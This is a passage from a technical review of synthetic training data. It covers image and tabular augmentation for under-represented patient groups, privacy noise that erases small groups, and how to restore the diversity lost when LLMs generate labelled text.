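L_Q(θ_aug) < L_Q(θ_base),

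where L_Q is the model's error on the target, θ_base is the model trained on the base data alone, and θ_aug is the model trained on the base data plus the synthetic data.

The outcome then depends on what S_aug contains. In bootstrapped augmentation, S_aug is the base dataset, so the generator learns only from records the developer already has. *Fair and robust early readmission risk prediction from electronic health records* describes such a generator, a "fairness-aware" diffusion model that learns only from the training records of one source domain. In external augmentation, S_aug contains additional information, such as records from another hospital, a generator already trained on other data, or expert knowledge of how a disease develops.

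Many projects combine outside knowledge with the base data by fine-tuning a pretrained image generator on that data. The outside knowledge helps only if it is relevant to the target, and a model trained on web pictures has probably learned rather little about chest X-rays of elderly women.

### What a bootstrapped generator cannot add

Let T stand for whatever the developer wants to know about the target, such as how often a disease occurs in a particular group. The base data S depend on T. The generator's settings depend on S and some random numbers, and the synthetic data S̃ depend on those settings and more random numbers:

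T → S → generator → S̃

For anyone who already has S, the only new thing in S̃ is chance. It follows that

I(T; S̃) ≤ I(T; S) and I(T; S, S̃) = I(T; S),

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The inequality is a standard theorem called the data-processing inequality. It means that synthetic data carry at most as much information about the target as the base data did. The equation means that adding them to the base data contributes no information at all.

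Suppose a dataset contains 20 patients from a rare group, and three of them have a disease. The estimated rate is 15%, with a standard error of about 8 percentage points. A generator fitted to these patients produces 2,000 more, and about 300 have the disease. The usual formula now gives a standard error of 0.8 points, but the real uncertainty is still about 8 points because all the information comes from the original 20 patients. Bi and colleagues report that analysts who treat synthetic data as real get badly miscalibrated confidence intervals for this reason.

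The argument holds only if the generator has learned from S alone, so it does not apply to external augmentation. It also describes what an ideal analyst could extract from the data, and neural networks fall short of that ideal.

### Regularisation, oversampling and SMOTE

Defenders of bootstrapped augmentation have a good reply here. A classifier with only 20 examples of a group can memorise them, just as Beery's classifier memorised 44 repeated deer. If a generator surrounds each example with plausible variants, memorising becomes harder and the classifier has to find a smoother rule. The variants add no information to the base data, but they help the classifier make better use of it. Discouraging memorisation in this way is called regularisation, and Kulynych's team accepts that synthetic data can serve this purpose.

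Much simpler methods do this too. Random oversampling repeats the rare records. SMOTE, which Chawla, Bowyer and colleagues (2002) introduced in *SMOTE*, creates new records by picking a rare example x_i, choosing one of its nearest rare neighbours x_j (usually from the closest five), and placing a point at random on the line between them:

x_new = x_i + λ(x_j − x_i), with λ drawn evenly between 0 and 1.

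Given two patients aged 82 and 88 with blood pressures of 150 and 130, SMOTE with λ = 0.25 produces a patient aged 83.5 with a blood pressure of 145. It could never produce one aged 95 from these two. The points in between may also be wrong. On the Adult census dataset, SMOTE did no better than discarding some of the majority records. Chawla and colleagues suggest that the rare examples were so spread out that the new points fell among the majority, which would cause false positives.

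Kulynych and colleagues cite two recent studies in which bootstrapped generators did about as well as random oversampling and SMOTE, or modestly better. These results are weak support for the generators, because the evidence for SMOTE itself is weaker than its popularity suggests. In *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic*, Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues (2026) found that inventors of new rebalancing methods reported beating SMOTE in 79.0% of the decided comparisons in their own papers. But independent studies found that the gains shrink with a strong classifier and a tuned decision threshold.

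The threshold matters because rebalancing inflates predicted risks, as the over-represented loose animals did in the driving example. If a developer oversamples a disease from 10% of the training set to half of it, a patient whose true risk is 10% gets a predicted risk of 50%. The rebalanced model flags the same patients as an ordinary model with its threshold lowered from 50% to 10%, but its probabilities are badly wrong. This is the damage to calibration that Intharah and colleagues warn resampling causes. Real classifiers are not perfect, so the two approaches can differ in practice. Still, lowering a threshold requires no synthetic data or retraining, so any generator should have to perform better than that simple change.

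*Beyond Synthetic Augmentation* (2025) found that CTGAN, a GAN designed for tables, did not improve on tuning the decision threshold. The paper also cites a study of 138 datasets in which threshold tuning significantly outperformed SMOTE for 75% of the learning methods. Some evidence does favor generators. In *TabSCM* (2026), diffusion models did significantly better than SMOTE on an artificially imbalanced credit dataset, and brought both kinds of error back to about their level in the balanced data.

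A simple mistake may also inflate published gains. Intharah's team estimates that 37% of SMOTE applications create the synthetic records before splitting the data into training and test sets. A synthetic patient can then lie halfway between a training patient and a test patient, so the classifier trains on a record very close to a test case.

### Diffusion models and fairness across hospitals

The most prominent positive result comes from Ktena, Wiles and colleagues (2024), in *Generative models improve fairness of medical classifiers under distribution shifts*. They trained diffusion models on three kinds of medical image and used the generated images to train diagnostic classifiers. For the tissue and skin images, they could also specify the hospital or patient group, so they generated equal numbers for each while keeping every diagnosis as common as in the real data.

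The table shows results on images from places that supplied no labelled training data. The percentages are relative changes compared with a classifier trained without synthetic images. AUC is the probability that a classifier ranks a random image with the disease above a random image without it.

| Images | What the generator learned from | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lymph node tissue | Labelled and unlabelled images from three training hospitals | Accuracy up 48.5% at a new hospital |
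| Chest X-rays | One American collection, CheXpert | Average AUC up 5.2%, gap between the sexes down 44.6% |
| Skin photographs | Labelled American images, plus unlabelled ones from the United States, Australia and Colombia | Sensitivity to high-risk conditions up 63.5% in Australia, gap between the sexes 7.5 times smaller |

Most of the 48.5% improvement has little to do with the generator. Hospitals stain tissue differently, and randomly changing the colours of the training images is a simple way to prepare a classifier for that. The 48.5% comes from using synthetic images and colour changes together, and the improvement over colour changes alone was 3.2%. The generator was more useful when labels were scarce. With only 100 labelled images from each of two training hospitals, it helped the classifier recover performance that other approaches needed 100 times as many labels to reach.

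For the skin photographs, the team removed patients until the training set had at most 100 images of the under-represented sex. Oversampling narrowed the gap between the sexes slightly, and the diffusion model narrowed it much more. However, the generator had also learned from unlabelled photographs taken in the places where the team tested the classifier, which none of the competing methods used. Some of the gain may therefore come from these extra photographs rather than the synthetic ones. The sex that was scarce in training was also over-represented in the Australian test set, so any improvement for that group counted heavily in the overall score.

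Kulynych and colleagues present this work as a success for external augmentation and credit it mainly to unlabelled images from the deployment setting. That description fits the skin experiment but not the chest X-rays, where the generator learned only from CheXpert and Ktena and colleagues requested images by diagnosis alone, without specifying sex or race. The classifier still improved on a separate dataset, and it did best when it trained only on synthetic images. This looks much more like regularisation, which is also how Ktena's team describes diffusion models. The result suggests that bootstrapped augmentation can sometimes help more than its critics expect, but it isn't evidence that a generator can supply a group missing from its training data.

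Ktena's team also asked dermatologists to assess synthetic skin images, and they judged only half good enough to diagnose. Their first diagnosis matched the condition the image was meant to show 56% of the time, while a different panel scored 54% on real images. The synthetic images therefore show recognisable diseases, but the team warns that mode collapse could still occur within a given condition and group.

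### Composing patients that the training data lack

*CompDiff enables fair and zero shot medical image generation across demographic intersections* (Ibrahim, Elen and colleagues, 2026) tested the harder case, using 62,094 training images from MIMIC-CXR, a public collection of chest X-rays. The rarest combinations of age, sex and race had only 47 to 92 images each, from 26 to 48 patients.

Most medical image generators read a patient's age, sex and race from the written prompt, along with the clinical findings. CompDiff handles them separately:

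1. One small network encodes age as a number, while sex and race each get their own code.
2. Another network combines the three codes into a description of the whole patient.
3. The diffusion model receives this description and one input for each attribute, next to the clinical text.
4. During training, extra classifiers check that each input still identifies the right age, sex or race.

In principle, a generator can learn how age affects an X-ray from all the elderly patients in its training data, and how sex affects it from all the women, then combine these and similar effects to generate X-rays for a type of patient missing from that data.

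To test this, the team removed the eight rarest combinations from one version of the training set and the next eight from another. They trained CompDiff and two rivals, RoentGen-v2 and FairDiffusion, three times on each version and compared the generated images with real ones from the missing groups. RoentGen-v2 puts the demographic details in the prompt, and FairDiffusion also adjusts how much weight each group gets in training. CompDiff had the lowest average FID in all 16 missing groups with a feature extractor trained on medical images, and in 12 of 16 with the standard extractor. Its average lead over RoentGen-v2 was clear, but its 1.2-point lead over FairDiffusion had a 95% confidence interval that just included zero.

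Two radiologists then rated images from the missing groups without knowing where they came from.

| Source | Realism (1 to 5) | Match with requested findings (−2 to +2) | Chosen as most realistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| CompDiff | 4.17 | +0.47 | 48% |
| FairDiffusion | 4.13 | +0.01 | 37% |
| RoentGen-v2 | 2.36 | −0.05 | 7% |
| Real X-rays | 4.92 | +0.75 | 92% |

These ratings are impressive for patients the generator had never seen, but they measure fidelity, and coverage was much worse. In a test on the full range of patients, CompDiff's images reached the neighbourhoods of only 13.9% of the real ones, compared with 9.9% and 8.4% for the two rival models. The guidance scale may partly explain the low coverage, since the team used 7.5, a setting at which Fan's ImageNet classifiers lost much of their accuracy.

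If a disease looks different in elderly Asian women in a way that doesn't follow from age, sex and race separately, no generator, whatever its architecture, can learn that difference from data that includes no such patients. CompDiff relies on an assumption about how the attributes combine, which is probably reasonable for the size of a ribcage but riskier for the signs of disease. Ibrahim and colleagues add that the racial categories may partly reflect scanners, hospitals or treatment patterns, which a generator could reproduce along with the anatomy.

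The most important test of synthetic images is whether they improve classifiers. Classifiers trained only on CompDiff's images reached an average AUC of 0.796 on real MIMIC-CXR images, compared with 0.785 for those trained on RoentGen-v2's. When the team trained classifiers on synthetic images first and real ones afterwards, CompDiff's images gave better results in 40 of 48 configurations. They also usually improved results for the patient groups on which classifiers did worst with RoentGen-v2. But these tests compare the two generators and don't show how much either adds to real images alone. The team also found no consistent advantage when it mixed real and synthetic images in the same training run.

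### When more synthetic images stop helping

Choosing how many synthetic images to add is a separate problem. In *Few-Shot Synthetic Data Generation with Diffusion Models for Downstream Vision Tasks*, Dushenev, Karpov and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned FLUX.2-dev, a pretrained image generator, on about 50 X-rays showing a rare finding. They generated about 1,000 synthetic ones and added different numbers of these to a classifier's training set. The rare class was a disease finding, not a patient group, but the difficulty is similar.

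The table gives results on real test images. A classifier's precision is the share of its alarms that were correct. F1 combines precision and recall at a single decision threshold, while PR-AUC summarises them over all thresholds and so measures how well the classifier ranks the images.

| Synthetic images per real case | Recall | F1 | PR-AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.130 | 0.193 | 0.846 |
| 1 | 0.318 | 0.407 | 0.848 |
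| 2 | 0.370 | 0.430 | 0.796 |
| 4 | 0.744 | 0.686 | 0.677 |
| 10 | 0.570 | 0.615 | 0.738 |
| 20 | 0.540 | 0.537 | 0.741 |

Dushenev's team uses F1 as its main measure and concludes that moderate augmentation works best. F1 peaks at four synthetic images per real one and then falls. The team suggests that too many generated samples "may distort the training distribution", but didn't test this explanation.

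The last column shows that the classifier ranked images worse at the ratio with the best F1 than at any other ratio, and considerably worse than with no synthetic images. The original classifier already ranked images well, but it found only 13% of cases because its threshold was too high. Lowering that threshold might have achieved much of the gain without a generator.

Because every synthetic image showed the disease, a classifier could also learn to treat traces of the generator as a sign of it. At 20 to one, about 95% of the positive training examples carried such traces, and none of the real test images did. This explanation is a guess, but anyone using the method could check it by generating healthy X-rays as well.

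The team's second dataset, photographs of cracks in magnetic tiles, gives a more favourable result. PR-AUC rose from 0.141 without synthetic images to 0.313 at four to one, so the classifier did get better at ranking. Training with synthetic cracks and no real ones gave the best score, 0.375. The real-only classifier was very poor, which probably left the generator more room to help.

### Testing without the missing patients

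Every result so far depends on real test images from the under-represented group. A developer who turns to synthetic data because a group is missing may have no such images. Kulynych and colleagues call this a circular dependency: the shortage that motivates augmentation also prevents anyone from finding out whether it worked. Cross-validation within the developer's own hospital measures performance only on the patients that hospital already has, so a model could improve there and still get worse at the hospital that eventually uses it.

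Testing on a handful of cases is not much more informative than not testing at all. If a classifier catches 16 of 20 cases in a group, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity runs from about 58% to 92%. If an augmented classifier catches 18 of 20, it might be better, or the difference might be due to chance.

Kulynych's team identifies a workable compromise for a developer with a few hundred real patients from the target population. The developer can set those patients' data aside for testing, train with synthetic data and find out whether it helped. This can work because testing a model may take only hundreds of examples, even when training it takes thousands. If another collection has real images of the group, it is also worth trying to retrieve them before generating any.

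Ibrahim's team also tried using synthetic patients to test a fixed classifier. They estimated its AUC separately for 27 combinations of age, sex and race, using either a small set of real test images or a larger set generated by CompDiff, and compared both estimates with the result from a large real reference set. In the nine rarest groups, where the small test set had only 6 to 47 images each, the average error was 0.074 with the real images and 0.023 with CompDiff's. In the nine largest groups the real images did better, with an error of 0.010 against 0.038.

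For Asian women aged 60 to 80, 51 real images gave an AUC of 0.878, with a confidence interval that excluded the reference value of 0.783. CompDiff's synthetic estimate was closer, at 0.777, but this result comes from a single classifier. The team could confirm that the synthetic estimates were accurate only because it had 28,174 real reference images. Without such a reference, a researcher would have a narrow confidence interval but couldn't tell whether it contained the true value.

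### How privacy noise erases small groups

Hospitals also use synthetic data for a quite different purpose, which is to share something like their records without exposing their patients. The strongest form of protection is differential privacy. A procedure A satisfies it if, for any two datasets D₁ and D₂ that differ in one person's record, and for any set of possible outputs O,

P[A(D₁) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε · P[A(D₂) ∈ O].

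With ε = 0.1, adding or removing one person can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most 1.11. Smaller values of ε give more privacy.

A common way to achieve this for a count is to add random noise from a Laplace distribution, which is symmetric with a sharp peak at zero. One person changes a count by at most one, whatever the size of the group, so the noise for every group needs an average size of 1/ε, or 10 when ε = 0.1. An error of 10 is 50% of a group of 20 but 0.05% of a group of 20,000.

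A generator needs many counts. If it makes ten overlapping queries and divides its privacy budget equally among them, each query gets ε = 0.01 and the average size of the noise rises to 100. Some noisy counts are then negative, and software typically replaces them with zero. For a group of n people and noise of average size b, the chance that the count becomes zero is ½e^(−n/b), and the average count after this correction is n + (b/2)e^(−n/b).

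| ε for the query | Group size | Average noise, as a share of the group | Chance the group disappears | Average count after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 20 | 50% | 6.8% | 20.7 |
| 0.1 | 20,000 | 0.05% | practically zero | 20,000 |
| 0.01 | 20 | 500% | 41% | 61 |
| 0.01 | 20,000 | 0.5% | practically zero | 20,000 |

The noise that deletes the group of 20 in 41% of releases also triples its average size, because replacing negative counts with zero removes the large negative errors but keeps the large positive ones. Small groups can therefore look larger than they are, with counts that are mostly noise. Even an empty category gets 50 nonexistent people on average, so a table with 1,000 empty combinations of attributes would gain about 50,000.

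### Unequal effects of private generators

In *Robin Hood and Matthew Effects*, Ganev, Oprisanu and De Cristofaro (2021) found both outcomes in practice. They compared three private generators on several datasets, including one of 49,983 discharges from Texas hospitals, where the task was to predict whether a patient had stayed a week or longer. For each setting, they trained ten generators and drew ten synthetic datasets from each. They then trained classifiers on the synthetic data and tested them on real records.

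PrivBayes builds its data from noisy counts and replaces negative counts with zero. As the arithmetic above would suggest, it made small groups larger, which Ganev's team calls a "Robin Hood" effect. PATE-GAN shrank them, which the team calls a "Matthew" effect. It splits the real records among several discriminators, which vote on whether an example looks real, and adds noise to the votes. Each discriminator therefore has very little to learn from about a rare group. When either sex made up less than a quarter of the Texas records, PATE-GAN generated hardly any records for that sex at almost every privacy level. A third generator, DP-WGAN, limits each record's influence on training and adds noise to the updates. It kept the ratio of women to men roughly right except at the strictest privacy settings.

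Ganev's team found that classifiers trained on synthetic data lost more accuracy on the smaller group, or lost it less predictably, whether the generator had shrunk that group or, like the Robin Hood generator, enlarged it. Extra records don't help much if noise determined what is in them. The larger groups usually lost accuracy too.

Under strict privacy, PATE-GAN's synthetic records also showed a link between sex and the outcome, even though the team had balanced the original records so that the two were unrelated. A researcher who had only the synthetic records could have reported the link as a finding.

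Ordinary mode collapse, as well as privacy noise, caused groups to go missing. When the number of eights in a set of handwritten digits was cut to a tenth, PATE-GAN produced no eights, even with the privacy protection switched off. A hospital would not have fixed this by relaxing its privacy settings.

In the Adult data, a classifier trained on real records was more accurate for women than for men, even when women were the minority. Comparing the two groups' accuracy after synthetic training could therefore understate how much that training reduced accuracy for women. *Disparate Impact in Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) instead compares each group's result with what the same kind of classifier achieves for that group when trained on real data.

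Small groups also have the most to lose from weak privacy, so leaving out the noise is not a safe alternative. *Privacy Is a Claim, Not a Property of Synthetic Data* (Zhao, Januszewicz and Jung, 2026) reviews attacks that try to determine whether a particular person's record was in the training data. These attacks succeed more often against people with unusual combinations of attributes, which average privacy scores can hide. Differential privacy, as defined above, limits the risk for every record, but many generators, including PATE-GAN and DP-WGAN, satisfy only a weaker version that allows a small probability of failure. Zhao's team warns that these failures can mainly affect rare and minority records.

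The most practical response is to decide in advance what the synthetic data must get right. For the 2020 census, the United States Census Bureau chose a set of important statistics and designed its noise to preserve them. Kulynych's team regards this as a model for private data sharing, although critics have objected to unequal effects on different places and groups. A hospital could likewise give more of its privacy budget to the counts for a small group, though this would add noise elsewhere. It has to make that choice before it releases the data, because generating more records afterwards won't restore a missing group. The people who receive the data are also unlikely to notice the loss, since they usually have no real records to compare it with.

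## Training examples written by instruction-tuned language models

Chat models can write labelled text, much as text-to-image models produce labelled pictures. Suppose an engineer wants a classifier that sorts film reviews into five grades, from very negative to very positive. She can ask a chat model for a very negative review, save it with that label, and repeat the request thousands of times.

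In *Synthetic Data Characterization via Training Dynamics*, Lago, Ezquerro and Vilares (2026) used four open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters to generate as many sentences as there are in SST-5, a standard set of film-review sentences with five grades. Classifiers trained on the synthetic sentences graded 38% to 43% of real test sentences correctly, compared with 58% for a classifier trained on the human ones. Part of the gap may come from the labels, since a model may distinguish positive from very positive differently than human readers do. Across the tasks they studied, they often had to generate 3 to 25 times as many examples as they needed, partly because they removed near-duplicates.

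### Decoding settings and repeated requests

A language model gives every possible next token a probability, and the decoding settings control how the software picks one. Sampling at temperature T raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1, so a temperature below 1 shifts probability towards the likelier tokens. Top-p sampling picks only from the smallest group of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p.

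Suppose the model is choosing the genre of the film under review, with probabilities of 0.6 for a drama, 0.3 for a comedy and 0.1 for a western. With p = 0.9, a common setting, the software keeps dramas and comedies and discards westerns. The engineer will get no reviews of westerns, however many reviews she requests. She can avoid this by setting both T and p to 1, if the provider allows it. In *Dynamic Context Evolution for Scalable Synthetic Data Generation*, Lingo and Chhajer (2026) could change neither setting for GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model.

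An instruction-tuned language model wrote exam questions in 200 batches of five. Each batch started with an empty context, so the model had no record of its earlier questions. In the last 50 batches, 34% of the questions were near-duplicates of questions from the first 50 batches. The figure was 8.4% when the model wrote creative-writing prompts and 4% when it wrote ideas about sustainable packaging.

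Later batches contain more repeats because there are more earlier questions to repeat. Independent requests with the same prompt all sample from the same distribution, so the model's output is no narrower at batch 200 than at batch 1. Lingo and Chhajer describe the rise in repeats as a progressive loss of diversity, which is a little misleading. How soon duplicates appear depends on how narrow the distribution is, as in the birthday test for GANs.

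### Chat templates

Software usually wraps each request in a chat template, a set of markers that show where the user's message ends and the model's answer begins. In *The Price of Format*, Yun, An and colleagues (2025) requested 1,024 random news headlines with and without the template. The headlines covered sport, health, politics and other subjects without the template, but were mostly science news with it.

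A plain request gave more varied output than the chat template in 41 of 45 combinations of nine tasks and five models. For story endings from Qwen2.5-7B, the average difference in meaning between two answers to the same prompt was 0.37 without the template and 0.18 with it. Output was still less varied than with a plain request when the ordinary words "user" and "assistant" replaced the template's special markers. The markers appeared throughout the model's instruction tuning, so they probably trigger the narrower style it learned there.

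Dropping the template isn't always possible, because many hosted services add it automatically. Dropping it can also make the model perform worse on some tasks. Yun and colleagues found that using the same format in training and in use was important for solving maths problems and following precise instructions. An engineer who needs thousands of examples in a fixed format depends on the model following such instructions.

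### How much variety each stage of training removes

A chat model starts as a base model, which has only learned to predict text. Developers then fine-tune it on example answers and usually train it on preferences, meaning judgements about which of two answers is better. Many add reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check.

In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) measured the loss of diversity at each stage of post-training in Olmo 3, a model family whose developers released the intermediate versions. The researchers generated 16 answers to each prompt and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The table gives the average change over 15 tasks, as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

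| Stage | Think version | Instruct version |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on example answers | −62 | −38 |
| Preference training | −4 | −23 |
| Reinforcement learning | +4 | −5 |
| Diversity left at the end | 38 | 34 |

The Think version learned from about 2.3 million reasoning examples, all written by two other models. The Instruct version's examples came from a wider range of sources. Its developers started from the fine-tuned Think model, so the broader data restored some of the variety that the narrower data had removed. The two versions are also harder to compare cleanly because the Instruct version was fine-tuned twice.

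A small part of the fine-tuning data can noticeably affect what a model writes. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026) cites research on an open model that tended to combine the name Elias with a lighthouse. The research traced this pattern to 3,053 stories in the model's post-training data.

A base model's answers differ partly in their mistakes, so some of the lost variety was not worth keeping. When Karouzos and colleagues compared only correct answers, 38% of the loss remained on a set of programming problems and 83% on a test of following instructions.

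On story prompts, the Think version's vocabulary score rose from 0.23 to 0.80 while its diversity of meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20, a drop that counting different words would have missed. A dataset can therefore contain thousands of differently worded reviews that all make the same few points.

### How a preference for familiar text sharpens the output

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, propose that preference training narrows output partly because people like familiar text. They call this typicality bias. Let π₀(y) be the base model's probability of producing answer y to some prompt. They assume that the reward an answer earns from human raters is

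r(y) = r_true(y) + α log π₀(y),

where r_true is how good the answer really is and α is the strength of the bias. If α is positive, raters give a higher score to the more typical of two equally good answers.

Preference training looks for a new distribution π that earns a high average reward without moving too far from the base model. It maximises

E_π[r(y)] − β · D(π‖π₀),

where β sets the penalty for moving away. D is the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence. The distribution that maximises this expression is proportional to π₀(y) · e^(r(y)/β). Substituting the biased reward gives

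π(y) ∝ π₀(y)^γ · e^(r_true(y)/β), with γ = 1 + α/β.

When several answers are equally good, the last factor is the same for all of them and cancels. The model then samples each answer in proportion to its base probability raised to the power γ, which is greater than 1 whenever raters have any typicality bias.

The table applies this to the three film genres, assuming that reviews of each would be equally good.

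| γ | Drama | Comedy | Western | Westerns expected in 1,000 reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 100 |
| 2 | 0.78 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 22 |
| 5 | 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.0001 | 0.1 |

For a single choice like this, γ = 2 has the same effect as a temperature of 0.5. Raising the temperature to undo this effect tends to make the text incoherent before it reaches 2, because temperature acts on each token separately, including those that keep the grammar and facts correct.

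Zhang and colleagues looked for the bias in real ratings by taking 6,874 pairs of answers that raters had judged equally correct and checking whether the more probable answer got a higher score for helpfulness. It usually did, and the estimated α was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another. Equally correct answers can still differ in quality, however, so if more probable answers are also clearer, some of the measured bias is a reasonable preference. The estimates also use the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer, so one can't find γ for a particular model just by inserting 0.57.

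Typicality bias is probably a cause of narrow output, but not the only one and maybe not the largest. The Think version of Olmo 3 lost most of its variety before preference training began. Zhang and colleagues measured a similar pattern in poems from Tulu 3, another open model. Diversity fell from 45.4% in the base model to 20.8% after fine-tuning on example answers, and to 10.8% after preference training. No raters compare answers during fine-tuning on examples, so the formula doesn't explain the first and larger drop.

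### Repetition within and between models

In *Artificial Hivemind*, the largest survey of repetition, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 26,070 real open-ended requests to chatbots, such as for slogans, stories or ideas. They tested more than 70 models on 100 of these requests and reported 25 models in detail, generating 50 answers per request from each. They measured the similarity of each pair of answers on a scale where identical answers score 1 and randomly paired answers to different requests score between 0.1 and 0.2.

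In 79% of cases, a model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Min-p sampling, a decoding method designed to increase variety, produced fewer near-identical answers at a temperature of 2, but 61% of pairs still had a similarity above 0.8.

Answers from different models were nearly as alike, with average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82. When the team asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, most of the 1,250 answers compared time to either a river or a weaver. Two versions of Qwen, a Chinese model family, wrote word-for-word the same motto for a self-help page. Jiang and colleagues suggest that developers may share sources of data or train on one another's output, but they couldn't check this for closed models.

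These figures have no human baseline. Answers to the same request are bound to be more similar than answers to unrelated ones, even when people write them. If fifty people wrote metaphors about time, several would also compare it to a river. The survey shows that models repeat themselves a lot, but not how much more than people would.

### What narrow data do to the model trained on them

In *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, Schaffelder and Gatt (2025) fine-tuned two Llama 3.1 models on answers to the same set of questions. The answers came from people, from a single Llama model, or from several models of similar size. The human answers were shorter than the synthetic ones (about 79 words versus 243) but shared fewer phrases with each other.

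The researchers then measured the perplexity of each fine-tuned model's output, which is how poorly the original Llama model predicted that output. A perplexity of 1 means that the original model predicted every token with certainty.

| Fine-tuning data | Perplexity, 8-billion-parameter model | Perplexity, 70-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.30 | 1.20 |
| One Llama model of the same size | 1.26 | 1.15 |
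| Several models of that size | 1.38 | 1.26 |
| People | 2.68 | 2.41 |

Training on a single source made the output even more predictable than before, while training on several sources made it slightly less predictable. Models trained on several sources were also better at predicting human answers they hadn't seen. Both effects were small compared with the effect of human data, as one would expect if the sources are as similar as Jiang and colleagues found.

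The experiment doesn't fully separate the effects of the number and choice of sources, because the single source was always a Llama model, and so was the model being trained. A single source from a different model family might give much of the same benefit.

Narrow data can also make a model worse at its task. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash write 1,000 competition maths questions each, one per request, and used another model to solve them. After three small models were fine-tuned on these questions and solutions, their average accuracy on three maths tests fell from 32.8% to 30.6%.

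### Specifying attributes and personas

Varying the prompt can produce more varied examples. In 2023, most people asked only for an example of each category, but Yu, Zhuang and colleagues also specified attributes such as length and style in *Large Language Model as Attributed Training Data Generator*. The resulting data trained better classifiers, and could match the results of the simple prompts at 5% of their ChatGPT querying cost. The team also found that data from the simple prompts had strong biases, including towards some regions.

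For film reviews, the engineer can combine ten genres, five lengths and four styles into 200 different requests for each grade. Westerns then appear as often as she wants, regardless of how often the model would produce them by default. But she has to know which attributes matter and how common each one is. If she requests every genre equally often, westerns will make up 10% of her data even if they account for 1% of real reviews.

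Lago and colleagues found that adding example sentences to the prompt, or asking for ambiguous sentences, did not reliably change how easily a classifier learned the data. But they used the same few examples in every request for a given dataset, so their prompts were longer without being more varied, which may explain the difference.

Developers can also give the model a persona, such as a retired teacher who dislikes musicals. Mozo Quesada and colleagues cite a study in which detailed personas alone did not make the vocabulary more diverse. Another option is to give the model a real document to rewrite in each request, which adds variety from outside the model.

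### Asking for several answers with probabilities

Zhang and colleagues propose a remedy called verbalized sampling, which is to ask the model for several answers at once, each with an estimate of its probability. They argue that a collapsed model gives its most typical response to any request. If asked for one joke, it gives the most typical joke, but if asked for five jokes with probabilities, it should give a typical spread of jokes, closer to what the base model learned. When they asked Claude 4 Sonnet to name American states with probabilities, its estimates were close to the states' frequencies in a large collection of web text.

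The method made creative writing 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as single requests did. With Tulu 3 after preference training, it kept about two thirds of the base model's diversity, while single requests kept less than a quarter. It also produced better maths questions for fine-tuning.

| How the questions were requested | Average accuracy after fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 32.8% |
| One at a time | 30.6% |
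| Five in a list | 34.3% |
| Five with probabilities | 36.1% |
| Five with probabilities, then five more in the same conversation, and so on | 37.5% |

About half of the total gain over single requests came from asking for a plain list. Adding probabilities contributed another 1.8 points.

*No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found no clear advantage in asking for probabilities over just asking for a list. On simple questions with many correct answers, GPT-4o gave 92.8% of the possible answers within its first 100 when the prompt just asked for all of them, and 77.6% with the original verbalized-sampling prompt. Adding probabilities to the list prompt gave 87.2%. With a small Llama model, this adapted prompt did slightly better than the list alone, at 93.8% against 92.4%. Listing short facts is easier than inventing maths problems, so both results could be right. An engineer can start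 with a list, which is simpler, and test whether asking for probabilities improves her data.

### Keeping a record of earlier examples

A list prevents repetition only within one request. Across thousands of requests, a program has to keep track of what the model has already written, and banning a fixed set of outputs isn't enough. Mozo Quesada and colleagues studied character names in 44,782 stories from 20 models. Banning the most overused names led the models to overuse other names, many of them invented.

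In their alternative, the model writes a story with placeholders for names, then suggests several sets of names with probabilities. A program keeps a running count of names and favours sets whose names have appeared less often. The chance that two randomly chosen characters share a name fell from 7.3% to 0.4%. Most of this drop came from the placeholders and suggested sets, which cut repeats by 89% on average before the program used its count.

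Lingo and Chhajer's system, Dynamic Context Evolution, applies a similar idea to whole examples:

1. The model writes five ideas and estimates how likely another model would be to produce each one.
2. A program discards every idea with an estimate of 10% or more.
3. It compares the rest with all the ideas stored so far and rejects any with a similarity above 0.85.
4. It adds the survivors to the store.
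5. It writes the next prompt, which lists recent ideas, overused themes and neglected categories, and adds a fresh instruction, such as designing packaging that costs nothing to make.

The system costs about $0.50 per 1,000 ideas. In the packaging experiments, near-duplicates between the first and last 50 batches fell from an average of 5.6% to zero. This drop is limited evidence for the full system, because the system rejects near-duplicates using the same threshold that defines them in the test, and removing duplicates alone also gave zero. The cluster counts are better evidence. The full system's packaging ideas formed 17 or 18 clusters in each of three runs, while plain prompting gave between 2 and 17.

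The effect on classifiers was mixed. With the number of categories held equal, the full system raised the score on packaging ideas from 17.1% to 19.3%. On exam questions, the score fell from 83.8% to 12.7%, mainly because the filters left only 54 training examples, compared with 355. With a looser limit on similarity, 164 examples remained and the score was 44.9%. These tests are weak evidence about real use because Lingo and Chhajer scored each classifier on held-out examples from its own synthetic dataset, so repeated questions could have raised the score for plain prompting.

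The second step is a concern for anyone who needs representative data. Of 1,000 packaging ideas that the model wrote without a filter, this step would have removed 852, including 826 that were obvious but not near-duplicates. Most real film reviews are fairly obvious too, and a classifier has to grade them correctly.

### When the output is too varied

Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, compare a model's variety with that of the people it is meant to imitate. Their measure is the probability that two independent answers to the same prompt match:

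C = Σ p(y)².

For the three film genres, the target's C is 0.36 + 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.46. The collision ratio R is the model's C divided by the target's. With γ = 2, the model's C is 0.65 and R is 1.42, so its output is too concentrated. A model that chose each genre a third of the time would have an R of 0.72. Its output would be over-dispersed, with more than three times the target's share of westerns.

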